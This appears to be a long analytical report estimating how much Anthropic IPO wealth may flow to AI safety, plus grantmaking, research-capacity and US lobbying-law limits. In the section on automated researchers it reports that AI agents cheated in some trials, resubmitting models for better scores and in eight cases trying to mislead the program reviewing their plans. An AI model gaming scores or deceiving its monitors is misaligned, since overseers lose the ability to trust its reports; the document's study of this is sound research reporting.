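The account now holds 400,000 shares, worth $33.2m at the listing price. The provider still has to sell them, perhaps after a wait, at the price at that time. The engineer can then recommend grants, with no deadline. If she pays out 9% a year, the median in the national study that Bridgespan cites, charities receive about $3m in the first year. If a third of that goes to AI safety, which was roughly Coefficient Giving's share in 2025, the field gets about $1m. A colleague who joined in 2025 and pledged the same number of shares would provide half as much.

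### The founders' pledge

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each co-founder's holding from the prospectus, the document that a company files before selling shares to the public. The seven holdings are nearly equal, at 241m to 245m shares each, and add up to 1.70bn, including some stock options. The founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity:

1.70bn shares × 80% × $83 = $113bn

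An Associated Press report carried by KSL gives a figure of $112bn, which implies a slightly lower share count. A founder who keeps the promise will still have about $4bn at the listing price.

Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out that these pledges are voluntary and that the founders can withdraw them. The founders' pledges are the largest of the Anthropic pools and have the weakest commitment behind them.

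### The employees' pledges and the match

Anthropic said in its filing that it had reserved more than 550m shares to meet pledges that employees made before 30 September. TechCrunch used this figure and a share price of around $95 to estimate that employees have pledged about $23bn and that the company's match will add about $53bn.

TechCrunch had to estimate the pledges from the size of the match, which the filing gives. At $95 a share, its $23bn estimate is about 242m shares. These would need 550m matching shares if about 154m earned the three-for-one match (462m shares) and 88m the one-for-one match (88m shares). About 84% of the reserved shares would then go to match gifts from longer-serving employees. The estimate depends on this split, because if every pledge earned three for one, 550m matching shares would imply only 183m pledged shares, or $17bn.

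Some of this money has already reached charity, although Faisal writes that none has. Protos found in the prospectus that Anthropic recorded a $2bn expense in the third quarter to match shares that employees donated in August, and handed over about 28m Class N shares in October. The employees' gifts were worth between $0.7bn and $2bn, depending on the match ratio. If the mix of ratios was the same as in the pledges, employees gave about $0.9bn and charities received about $2.9bn in total.

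This is the most secure money in the Anthropic total, because neither the employees nor the company can take it back, but it is a small part of what they have promised. Even if all 28m matching shares came out of the 550m reserve, the other 95% of the reserve still depended on employees acting.

### The Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, about 847m shares worth about $80bn at $95 each, to a new Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic compares the fund to the OpenAI Foundation, but the OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns part of a company, whereas Anthropic owns all of its fund, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*. The fund is a limited liability company, a form with no required payout. When Anthropic announced the plan, stockholders still had to approve it, and the company had not published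 full details of how it would govern the fund.

The shares are firmly set aside but still under the company's control, and nobody outside Anthropic can force it to spend them by a particular date. The fund's first commitment is $200m, or 0.25% of its value, for a study of how AI affects jobs. It may also give to nonprofits or directly to communities that lose work to automation, but it may not pay for lobbying or political campaigns.

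Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund each time the valuation rises by more than 50%. The first threshold is about $124.50 a share, and the price reached $123.20 on 3 December, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). If the price crosses the threshold, the board could add shares worth about $42bn.

### What the pools are worth

All the pools consist of shares in one company, so their values rise and fall together. The table shows their value at four prices from the first weeks of trading: the lowest price (on 25 November), the listing price, the $95 that TechCrunch used, and the closing price on 3 December.

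| Pool | Shares | At $73.85 | At $83 | At $95 | At $121.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 1,361m | $101bn | $113bn | $129bn | $165bn |
| Employees' pledges | 242m | $18bn | $20bn | $23bn | $29bn |
| Company match | 550m | $41bn | $46bn | $52bn | $67bn |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847m | $63bn | $70bn | $80bn | $103bn |
| Total | 3,000m | $222bn | $249bn | $285bn | $363bn |

Between 25 November and 3 December the total rose by $142bn, more than seventy times what donors spend on AI safety in a year, without any founder or employee having to promise anything new. Any single figure for the Anthropic money is therefore out of date within days.

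The share price could also fall a long way. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation in late November was about 40 times its sales over the previous twelve months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. The newspaper lists slower construction of data centres and competition from cheaper models as the main risks. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) adds that investors have only a limited financial record to judge the company by.

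Sales by charities could push the price down. The 3bn shares in the table are about three times the 980m that Anthropic and its shareholders offered at the listing. The market could probably absorb the sales if charities sold a tenth of their shares each year, but if they all sold within a few months, they would get less than the quoted price. 80,000 Hours gave the same warning about FTX's founders in 2021.

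### When the owners can sell or give

A lock-up is an agreement by which insiders promise not to sell or transfer most of their shares for a period after a listing. Anthropic's has more than twenty release dates. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* sets them out from the prospectus, and the main ones are:

| When | What the lock-up releases |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 316m shares held by employees and other insiders who aren't founders |
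| By early February 2027 | Four more batches, bringing the total to about 1.6bn |
| After the 2026 results, probably in January | Up to 1.7bn |
| After the first-quarter results, or by mid-May 2027 | Up to 3bn, and founders may transfer up to 29% of their holdings |
| After the third-quarter results, or by mid-November 2027 | Up to 1.9bn, and the rest of the founders' shares |

These are the maximum amounts holders may sell, and many will keep their shares. The final numbers also differ slightly from this version of the prospectus. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) gives up to 303m for the batch due on 15 December, compared with 299m in the earlier schedule.

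Employees face a second restriction. They can sell 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the company's first results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most of them must sell through a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and the first sale under it. They therefore can't sell quickly if the price falls or if they want cash for an urgent grant.

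The Associated Press reports that many employees can neither sell nor donate most of their shares until spring 2027. A funder who hopes that Anthropic's donors will pay for a project in early 2027 is relying mostly on the August gifts and the first releases.

The founders have to wait longer. The 29% that they may transfer by mid-May comes to about 490m shares, worth $41bn at the listing price, and the rest is locked up until the autumn. But the lock-up doesn't prevent Dario and Daniela Amodei from giving large sums now. In November, a day after trading began, each sold more than $280m of stock to the banks that ran the listing. Together, the proceeds equal about 30% of the AI safety field's 2026 budget. Both had also sold shares in April, when Anthropic arranged for investors to buy stock at $25.91.

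The April price also shows why a donor might wait. Anyone who sold a share then and gave away the cash gave $25.91, while someone who held on until 3 December could give $121. An employee who saw that rise may be reluctant to sell early, even for a cause she thinks is urgent.

### Whether the donors will follow through

There is some historical reason to doubt that the founders will give all they have pledged. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". When Todd counted the effective altruism movement's money in 2021, he assumed that the entrepreneurs in Founders Pledge would give only a quarter of what they had promised. The same discount would cut the Anthropic founders' $113bn to $28bn.

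Soskis thinks AI donors may give faster than earlier donors because they see AI as both extremely dangerous and extremely promising. Adam Nash, the chief executive of Daffy, also expects this younger generation to give quickly and says they are giving now. Nash wants these donors as customers, but the August gifts partly support his view, because employees gave shares worth hundreds of millions of dollars three months before they could sell any on an exchange.

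Those gifts are weaker evidence about grants. The match gives an employee a strong incentive to put shares into a donor-advised fund, but she has no comparable reason to grant the money quickly afterwards. TechCrunch similarly says that donor-advised funds may limit the early effect of the donations.

The founders have less to gain from acting early, and they have been very busy. But their pledge is public, and breaking it would embarrass a company that presents itself as unusually responsible. I expect most of them to give a good deal eventually, but that could mean the 2040s, which may be too late for AI safety.

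### How much might go to AI safety

TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to organisations linked to effective altruism. The second group extends beyond AI safety. Faisal names Longview and GiveWell, which mostly funds global health, as likely recipients. Other causes are preparing for the money too. GiveDirectly has secured investment for a supply of cheap mobile phones so that it can send cash to many more poor households. Cameron Meyer Shorb runs the Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, and expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal causes.

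Some of the giving is unrelated to effective altruism. Anthropic gave $50m to the city of San Francisco in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children.

Most employees may not be effective altruists. Dagens PS cites a Financial Times count of more than 60 current and former employees who have promised at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can. That would be roughly 2% of the about 2,650 employees in the matching programme. Many people who share the movement's views never sign its pledge, and early employees, who own the most stock, may be more likely to share those views. Still, we can't assume that the typical participant has already settled on AI safety.

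Past giving offers a rough range. AI received about 10% of the effective altruism movement's donations in 2019, and it will receive a little over 40% of Coefficient Giving's in 2026. Anthropic's donors know more about AI than most philanthropists and may give more than 40% to it, but they may feel they already work on AI safety all day and prefer to give to something else.

The Public Benefit Fund probably belongs lower. Its stated purpose is to increase the benefits of AI for humanity, and its first project is about jobs. The OpenAI Foundation, which has a similarly broad purpose, gives perhaps 3–25% of its money to AI safety.

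### A low and a high case

The expected-use formula multiplies the value of each pool by the chance that its owner gives, the field's share, and the fraction that pays for work in time. If the window runs five years, from 2027 to 2031, and gifts reach foundations and donor-advised funds by the end of 2027, four years remain for grants.

In the low case, the share price falls to half the listing price, the founders give a quarter of what they pledged, and employees give 70% of what they pledged. AI safety gets 10% of these gifts and 3% of what the Public Benefit Fund spends. The founders' foundations pay out 5% a year, the employees' accounts 9%, and the fund 1%.

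In the high case, the price stays at $121, founders give 90% and employees 95%. AI safety gets 40% of their money and 25% of the fund's. The founders pay out 10% a year, the employees 20% and the fund 5%.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | $56bn × 0.25 × 0.10 × 0.19 = $0.3bn | $165bn × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.34 = $20bn |
| Employees and match | $33bn × 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.31 = $0.7bn | $96bn × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.59 = $22bn |
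| Public Benefit Fund | $35bn × 1 × 0.03 × 0.04 = under $0.1bn | $103bn × 1 × 0.25 × 0.19 = $5bn |
| Total over five years | $1.0bn | $47bn |
| Average per year | $0.2bn | $9.3bn |
| Compared with 2026 spending of $1.85bn | 11% | Five times as much |
| Fall in the value of a dollar | 10% | 83% |

The last row assumes that the field would otherwise spend $1.85bn in each of the five years. On 80,000 Hours' scale, AI safety's neglectedness score falls by less than 0.1 points in the low case and by about 1.6 points in the high case.

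No single input explains the very large gap between the cases. The price accounts for a factor of about three, AI safety's share of the personal giving for a factor of four, and the founders' follow-through for a factor of 3.6. Better information about any one of them would still leave a wide range.

If the two cases are equally likely, the value of a dollar falls by about 47%. Averaging the two totals first would wrongly give 72%.

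The high case also assumes that organisations can turn $9.3bn a year into useful work, five times what the whole field now spends. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that spending philanthropic money well is hard and "not an automatic step".

The new money matters much less for work that has to happen in 2027. If the $2.9bn from August pays out 9% in the year and 40% of that goes to AI safety, the field gains about $100m, which lowers the value of a dollar by around 5%. Employees who give more in the spring will add to this, but few of their grants are likely to pay for work before the end of the year.

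Anthropic's share price may also be inversely related to the time available to use the money. The shares will probably be worth most if AI advances quickly, which would leave the field less time to spend the proceeds. A donor who ignores this and multiplies an average price by an average window will get too high an answer from the formula.

### Ransohoff's estimate for the whole industry

Ransohoff's estimate of at least $37bn a year covers the OpenAI Foundation as well as Anthropic's founders and employees. She published it in May, when a funding round valued Anthropic at $58.90 a share, and before the Public Benefit Fund existed. With the fund included, the Anthropic pools come to $249bn at the listing price. Adding the OpenAI Foundation's stake of up to $275bn gives about $524bn. At her 10% payout rate, that is $52bn a year, or $64bn at Anthropic's 3 December share price.

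The payout rate matters more than the update. The estimate assumes that foundations, individual donors and a company-owned fund all give a tenth of their assets every year, but the OpenAI Foundation has been giving about 0.4%. If it continues at that rate and every Anthropic pool pays out 9%, the total is about $23bn a year, less than Ransohoff's figure even though the assets have grown by 40%. The total would be lower still until the founders have transferred their shares.

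Her number is best read as what the owners intend to give if share prices hold, and the Associated Press calls it "intended philanthropy".

### Whether the money will pay for criticism of AI companies

Some AI safety groups want governments to restrict what Anthropic and its rivals build. Dagens PS writes that Anthropic wants to help make AI safe but also earns its money by developing it. People disagree about whether donors who got rich from Anthropic shares will fund work that could hurt the company.

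The financial worry applies even to generous donors. A founder who gives away 80% still owns billions of dollars of Anthropic stock, and an employee who pledges some shares usually keeps others. Shares still held in a donor-advised fund raise the same problem. If a campaign for strict limits on AI training succeeded, the share price might fall and leave the donor less to give to other causes, so she could refuse to fund the campaign even if she never considered her own wealth.

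Donors' beliefs may matter more than their finances. Most people who work at Anthropic have decided that building advanced AI carefully is better than leaving it to others. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company's central plan is to use AI to speed up its own AI research, and it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. An employee who agrees with that plan is unlikely to fund a campaign to ban it, even after selling her shares.

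The older funders have ties to the company too. Karnofsky, who used to help run Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei and sold Anthropic shares in April. Moskovitz and Tuna put their stake into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit from it personally, but the nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Tallinn was an early investor. A critic of Anthropic who wants money from someone with no stake in the company therefore has fewer options than a list of AI safety funders suggests.

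One reply is that thousands of employees choose their own charities and don't all think alike, so a group that most of them dislike needs only a few supporters. This argument applies well to the employees' accounts but poorly to the Public Benefit Fund, which has a single owner. Another reply is that a donor-advised fund can sell its Anthropic shares and buy something else, so its grants no longer depend on the company's success. That addresses the financial worry about those shares, but not the donor's beliefs or the stock she kept.

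The strongest reply is that if Anthropic's donors pay for technical research, other funders can move money from it to the groups that Anthropic's donors avoid. Suppose those groups now receive a tenth of the field's budget, or about $0.9bn over five years. In the high case, a dollar given to work that the new donors like loses more than 80% of its value, while a dollar given to the groups they avoid loses none. If other funders then move $1bn to those groups, a dollar given there loses about half its value. But the other funders would have to want to fund these groups, and several own Anthropic shares or have given shares to nonprofits whose budgets depend on the share price.

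## What limits spending on technical safety research

The high case for Anthropic's money assumed that organisations could turn an extra $9.3bn a year into useful work. The legal limits on lobbying don't apply to technical research, but someone still has to propose each project and someone else has to judge it. The grantee then has to find researchers, people senior enough to supervise them, AI models to study and computers to run the experiments on. A shortage at any of these steps can delay spending.

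### From call to decision

In early 2025 Coefficient Giving, then still called Open Philanthropy, planned to spend about $40m on technical research over five months. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. The applicant sends a 300-word outline, and staff reply within two weeks.
2. If they are interested, the applicant sends a research plan, timeline and budget. Staff try to decide within about two months.
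3. Lawyers check the grant before any payment.
4. The work itself typically takes six months to two years for a single project.

Even without delays, results arrive about 9 to 27 months after the first email. Grants could range from $50,000 to $5m. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published how many people applied or received grants, but its technical team's average grant that year was under $0.8m. At that size, $40m would pay for about 50 projects.

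The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, runs the Alignment Project, which funds alignment research. This is the part of technical safety research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, applications opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September. AISI planned to shortlist applicants within a week, pair each with an expert for four weeks to improve their proposal, and decide by 19 November.

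UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, of which 101 were shortlisted and 60 won grants averaging about £450,000. Ministers announced the grants on 20 February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That was five months after the application deadline and three months later than planned, though some winners may have heard sooner.

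Money limited how many projects this round could fund. The fund started with just over £15m, and new contributors raised it to £27m. At the average grant size, £15m would have covered only about 33 of the 60 projects funded. We don't know whether the other 27 projects were weaker, or by how much.

Resolution got its $160m from Coefficient without an open call. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the process took six weeks from the first conversation. Coefficient committed $108m outright, and the other $52m depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. This suggests that Coefficient saw hiring and computing power as the likely limits on Resolution's spending.

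| Round | Money | Applications | Awards | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | About $40m planned | No published figure | No published figure | About two and a half months planned, plus writing time |
| Alignment Project, 2025–26 | £27m (about $36m) | Over 800 | 60 | Five months from deadline to announcement |
| Resolution, 2026 | $160m | No open call | 1 | Six weeks |

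Other open funding rounds have been smaller. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports over 300 applications for 20 grants of up to £200,000 in its programme to protect infrastructure and other social systems from AI risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients sharing a little over $5m.

That one decision moved more than four times as much money as the Alignment Project's 60 decisions, in about a quarter of the time. But it also took up some of the field's scarcest people. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was AISI's chief scientist, and Resolution lists two more founders from the AISI team that ran the Alignment Project. In February, AISI promised a second round for the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. AISI gave no reason there, but losing those people probably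 made another round harder to run.

### People who can judge proposals

Muehlhauser expects a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient to direct more than $30m in grants in the first year, and plausibly more than $100m. In late 2025 the technical team had three grant investigators, who had handled over $140m that year. That averages nearly $50m each, which is within Muehlhauser's range.

At $30m to $100m per person, the field's 2026 budget of $1.85bn needs 19 to 62 grantmakers. The extra $9.3bn in the high case would need another 93 to 310. These estimates are rough because the amount each person can move depends heavily on the kind of grant. Finding a gap in the field, recruiting a founder and helping to set up an organisation takes far longer than renewing a good grantee's funding. Coefficient has been shifting towards this slower work, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says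 Coefficient closed an open call for proposals to make time for it.

A shortage of grantmakers also affects which research gets funded. Open Philanthropy admitted that the 21 research areas in its 2025 call leaned towards subjects its evaluators already knew. An excellent proposal outside those subjects might have nobody to assess it.

Coefficient has tried to hire more grantmakers, but it extended an application deadline in May because too few people had applied. In the comments on Muehlhauser's post, a reader recalled that one of Muehlhauser's colleagues had asked for people with six or more years of work experience. Muehlhauser disagreed, saying that generalist jobs often suit new graduates and that four colleagues who joined at about that stage had moved large sums within 18 months. Another commenter pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Muehlhauser also said that Coefficient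 can take on only so many beginners before it needs more experienced managers.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses temporary recommenders, who investigate applicants for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars in grants. So part of the shortage arises because Coefficient wants to investigate thoroughly and to create projects as well as choose among them. A funder with lower standards could spend faster but would make more bad grants.

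### People who can do and supervise the research

Researchers are scarce too. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study from Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they have far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. Coefficient Giving says much the same about the whole field. Both had a motive to say so, since Anthropic was presenting a way to automate the work and Coefficient was recruiting. But Coefficient has also committed $52m based on the view that hiring may hold Resolution back.

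The hardest people to find are those who can choose a good question, spot a flawed experiment and teach others to do the same. A laboratory with money for twenty junior researchers and nobody to supervise them will probably produce a lot of poor papers. Supervisors also take time to train. This summer, Anthropic researchers comparing AI systems with experienced humans recruited people who had a relevant published paper and at least a year in technical AI safety. Their average experience was 2.5 years. Someone who enters the field in early 2027 would reach that average in mid-2029, halfway through the five-year window used for the Anthropic estimates, and would probably need longer before being ready to lead a team.

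Scientists who already run research groups can start leading safety projects sooner. Open Philanthropy saw many researchers switch to safety work and produce useful results. The Alignment Project gave grants to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour, and to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who want to make AI training more predictable. Such researchers may know little about AI safety at first, but they already know how to supervise a project.

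New organisations can start quickly if experienced founders are available. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates Resolution's founding to June, and Resolution announced its grant in early July. But all seven founders named in the article came from AISI or the research nonprofit Timaeus. If a team moves from one safety organisation to another, the field gains a better-funded team but no extra researchers, at least until the old employer replaces those who left.

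Founders without that background take longer to fund. Open Philanthropy warned that new organisations would face more checks and a higher bar than other applicants. The incubator Catalyze Impact has helped start 11 AI safety groups in one cohort, but starting a group is much easier than building one that can spend $10m a year well. According to Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, funders get no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. Coefficient Giving has launched a separate call, *Project Tailwind*, to find more founders.

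Higher pay might help. Coefficient has encouraged its grantees to raise salaries, and Resolution says it pays well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer, though it can't match the shares that AI companies give their staff. Higher pay adds to the supply of safety researchers if it brings in people from outside the field, but if laboratories are mostly bidding for the same people, it mainly raises their salaries.

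### Computing power

Computing power could let the field spend much more without hiring proportionally more researchers. Suppose a hypothetical laboratory employs 50 researchers at $300,000 each, including overheads, and spends $15m a year. If each researcher could also make good use of $500,000 of computing a year, the laboratory could spend $40m with the same staff. In the expected-use formula, this extra spending would raise w, the fraction of the money that organisations turn into useful work in time.

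Funding research expenses such as access to commercial models saves grantmakers' time, because a bill is simpler to check than a plan for a new institute. Open Philanthropy expected to speed up some grants for expenses of this sort. The Alignment Project offers cloud credits for experiments beyond what most academics can afford. Resolution plans to spend on running AI models as research assistants and on small and medium-sized experiments, but it has ruled out large training runs.

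More computers won't help a team that has run out of good experiments, and money can't buy access to every model that researchers would like to study. Anyone can download a small open model and retrain it, but a half-trained version of a leading commercial model is available only to its developer and the people the developer lets in. Some of the most relevant experiments therefore depend on a company's permission.

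### What automated researchers have done

The best argument for spending heavily on computing is that AI systems might do the research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

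For each failure, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, the kind of chip used to train AI. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests, and the agents could see one another's scores before trying again. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers threw out methods that made the small model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

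Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents reduced all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

An AI agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 one researcher would receive for an eight-hour day. The $960 excludes the cost of the GPUs and of the people who built the tests.

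The agents also beat 28 human researchers, but the humans had up to eight hours to think of a method and couldn't test or improve it, while the agents tried about 150. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the average human proposal. Against the best human proposal, Anthropic reports a lead of only 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as direct, and they note that picking the best of 150 noisy scores inflates the agents' results.

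In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5, a somewhat weaker model, worked on fixing an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it brought the unfinished version's safety score to 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. This result is the most relevant to future systems, and only Anthropic could have produced it.

These results don't show that AI agents can do open-ended safety research. All ten problems came with a score that the agents could use to measure their progress. No such score exists for research on how people can supervise a system that understands its work better than they do, and a wrong answer might look convincing. Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to this kind of research. They also did not check whether the improvements survive heavy further training on other tasks.

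*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on AI research in general rather than safety research. The agents got six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a very small sample, and later models may do better.

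For now, automation saves researchers time on problems that people already know how to measure. People still have to notice new failures, build trustworthy tests and check the results. Checking matters because agents sometimes cheat, as Chen and colleagues found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating was fairly harmless, such as resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight cases the agents tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans.

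Technical safety research won't use billions of dollars soon, because the known problems are cheap to work on and new ones need human effort before they need much money. That could change. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when AI systems work on their own for days, and they expect studying those failures to take many long, expensive runs.

### Do good projects go without money?

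People in the field disagree about whether AI safety needs more money or already has more than it can use well. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post, who has sometimes recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10m: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. They don't all do technical research. If he was right, at least $50m of worthwhile work lacked funding while Coefficient said it couldn't find enough grantmakers. Another commenter replied that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five organisations, most within the past year.

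Muehlhauser wouldn't discuss particular groups, but he gave four reasons why a good one might still be short of money:

- It wants funders other than Coefficient, and their money is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient's bar.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and Coefficient can't reassess every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting in Coefficient's queue.

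Only the second reason means that extra money would fund weaker projects. In the third and fourth cases, the project may be excellent, and a donor who already knows the group well could do a lot of good by funding it now. The first reason is a real shortage of money, but Coefficient can't fix it by giving more.

Those who think money is plentiful point to a shortage of applications and to projects that funders had to create themselves. Established groups have also raised large sums. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments that one technical laboratory secured from several funders in 2025.

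There is some evidence that extra money hasn't yet led to worse grants. Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient, said that when its technical team tripled in size, its grantmaking slightly more than tripled, while the good done per dollar stayed about the same. We would expect this if good projects had gone unfunded because there weren't enough staff to assess them. But this is an internal judgement about recent grants, so it could easily be wrong. It also covers growth only to roughly $140m a year, so it is weak evidence about what would happen at several billion.

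Proposals that narrowly missed funding would provide better evidence. For instance, if funders published their scores for the 41 projects that the Alignment Project shortlisted and then rejected, outsiders could see whether another £10m would have bought work nearly as good as the first £27m.

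## What limits spending on policy and advocacy

Policy work suffers from most of the shortages that slow technical research. It also faces a legal limit, because US law restricts which kinds of money can pay for which activities. The work falls into four parts:

- Research, such as a study of how governments could inspect AI companies.
- Education of officials, such as a briefing for congressional staff on what new AI models can do.
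- Lobbying, which means pressing legislators to support or oppose legislation, or urging the public to press them.
- Elections, which includes gifts to candidates and advertisements for or against them.

Most of the money donors have already set aside from the new AI fortunes is charitable, so it can fund research and education freely and lobbying only in small amounts, but it can't be spent on elections.

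### Which money can pay for what

| Kind of money | Research and education | Lobbying | Elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Yes | Only through general grants to charities that lobby | No |
| Donor-advised fund | Yes | Mostly through general grants to charities that lobby | No |
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Yes | A limited amount | No |
| 501(c)(4) advocacy group | Yes | No limit | Yes, but not as its main activity |
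| A person's own money | Yes | No limit | Capped gifts to candidates; no cap on independent spending |

A private foundation owes tax on anything it spends to influence legislation or a particular election, according to the IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures*. It can still support a charity that lobbies. In an example from the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a charity tells a foundation that it does a little lobbying on state mental health laws. The foundation owes no tax on its grant, even if the charity later spends the money on that lobbying, as long as the foundation didn't earmark it for lobbying.

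Foundations may also give to 501(c)(4) groups, but they must make sure the group spends the grant only on its stated purpose and must report on the grant to the government, according to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*. A foundation could pay an advocacy group to write a study, but not to campaign for a bill.

The rules for donor-advised funds are similar. The U.S. Code taxes grants from these accounts if they go to individuals or serve purposes that aren't charitable. Once an Anthropic employee has put shares into such an account, she can't use them to support a candidate or a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.

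The employee also has strong financial reasons to choose charity. If Anthropic matches her gift three for one, $1m of shares becomes $4m in her donor-advised fund. If she gave the same shares to a 501(c)(4), the group would get only $1m. She would still avoid capital gains tax on the shares, but she couldn't deduct the gift, as an archived IRS chart, *Common Tax Law Restrictions on Activities of Exempt Organizations*, shows. Gifts to candidates don't avoid capital gains tax, according to a correction to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*.

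The New Indian Express reports that Anthropic has also said the equity in its Public Benefit Fund will not go to lobbying or political giving. The main exception is the founders' pledged shares. The founders still own these shares, so they could spend them on politics, although it is unclear whether that would count towards their pledges.

### Where research ends and lobbying begins

The limits on charities are looser than they sound because the legal definition of lobbying is narrow. According to *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung 2025), a charity generally isn't lobbying when it publishes nonpartisan research, testifies at a legislature's official request, or discusses broad social issues without addressing specific legislation. It also isn't lobbying when it contacts a government agency about something other than legislation. So a charity could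 spend millions urging the US Commerce Department to tighten its rules on chip exports without using any of its lobbying allowance.

A charity still risks having its advocacy counted as lobbying. Chung notes that an article urging the public to react to a general policy position can count as lobbying even if it doesn't mention a bill.

### How much a charity may lobby

A public charity can choose to have its lobbying judged by a formula, known as the 501(h) expenditure test. IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the rates, which fall as the charity grows. For a charity that spends $10m a year on its charitable purposes, the sum is:

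| Part of the charity's spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $8.5m | 5% | $425,000 |
| Total: $10m | 6.5% on average | $650,000 |

Only a quarter of this, $162,500, can go to grassroots lobbying, which means asking the public to contact legislators.

The allowance stops growing at $1m, which a charity reaches when it spends $17m a year:

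$225,000 + 5% × ($17m − $1.5m) = $1m

A charity that spends $100m can therefore legally spend no more on lobbying than one that spends $17m. Ten independent charities that spend $10m each could together spend $6.5m on lobbying. Donors can enable more lobbying by funding several medium-sized charities instead of one very large one, but each will need its own director and experienced staff.

A charity can go over the limit in a single year and keep its tax exemption, but it pays a 25% tax on the excess. If the $10m charity spends $1m on lobbying, it is $350,000 over and owes $87,500. It loses its exemption if it normally spends more than 150% of its allowance, which is $975,000 in this example. The IRS looks at a four-year period, so the charity couldn't spend $1m on lobbying every year and just pay the tax.

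Very few charities use this test; a 2012 article cited by Chung found that under 2% of eligible charities had chosen it. The others must keep lobbying from becoming a "substantial part" of their activities, a standard with no fixed numerical limit. A cautious charity may therefore lobby much less than the law allows, and signing up for the test would be an easy way to find out how much lobbying it is allowed to do.

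Britain has no equivalent of the $1m ceiling. The Charity Commission for England and Wales lets a charity campaign for a change in the law if the change would further its charitable purpose. Campaigning can't be the charity's only continuing activity, and it can't support a party or candidate. Separate spending limits apply to some campaigning before elections. A British charity with £10m a year could still spend several million pounds campaigning for an AI bill. Donors may find it easier to fund advocacy with charitable money in London than in Washington, but American law matters more because most leading AI companies are in the United States.

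### What both sides spent on the 2026 midterms

Two networks did most of the election spending on AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, whose donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1m, wants stronger safeguards.

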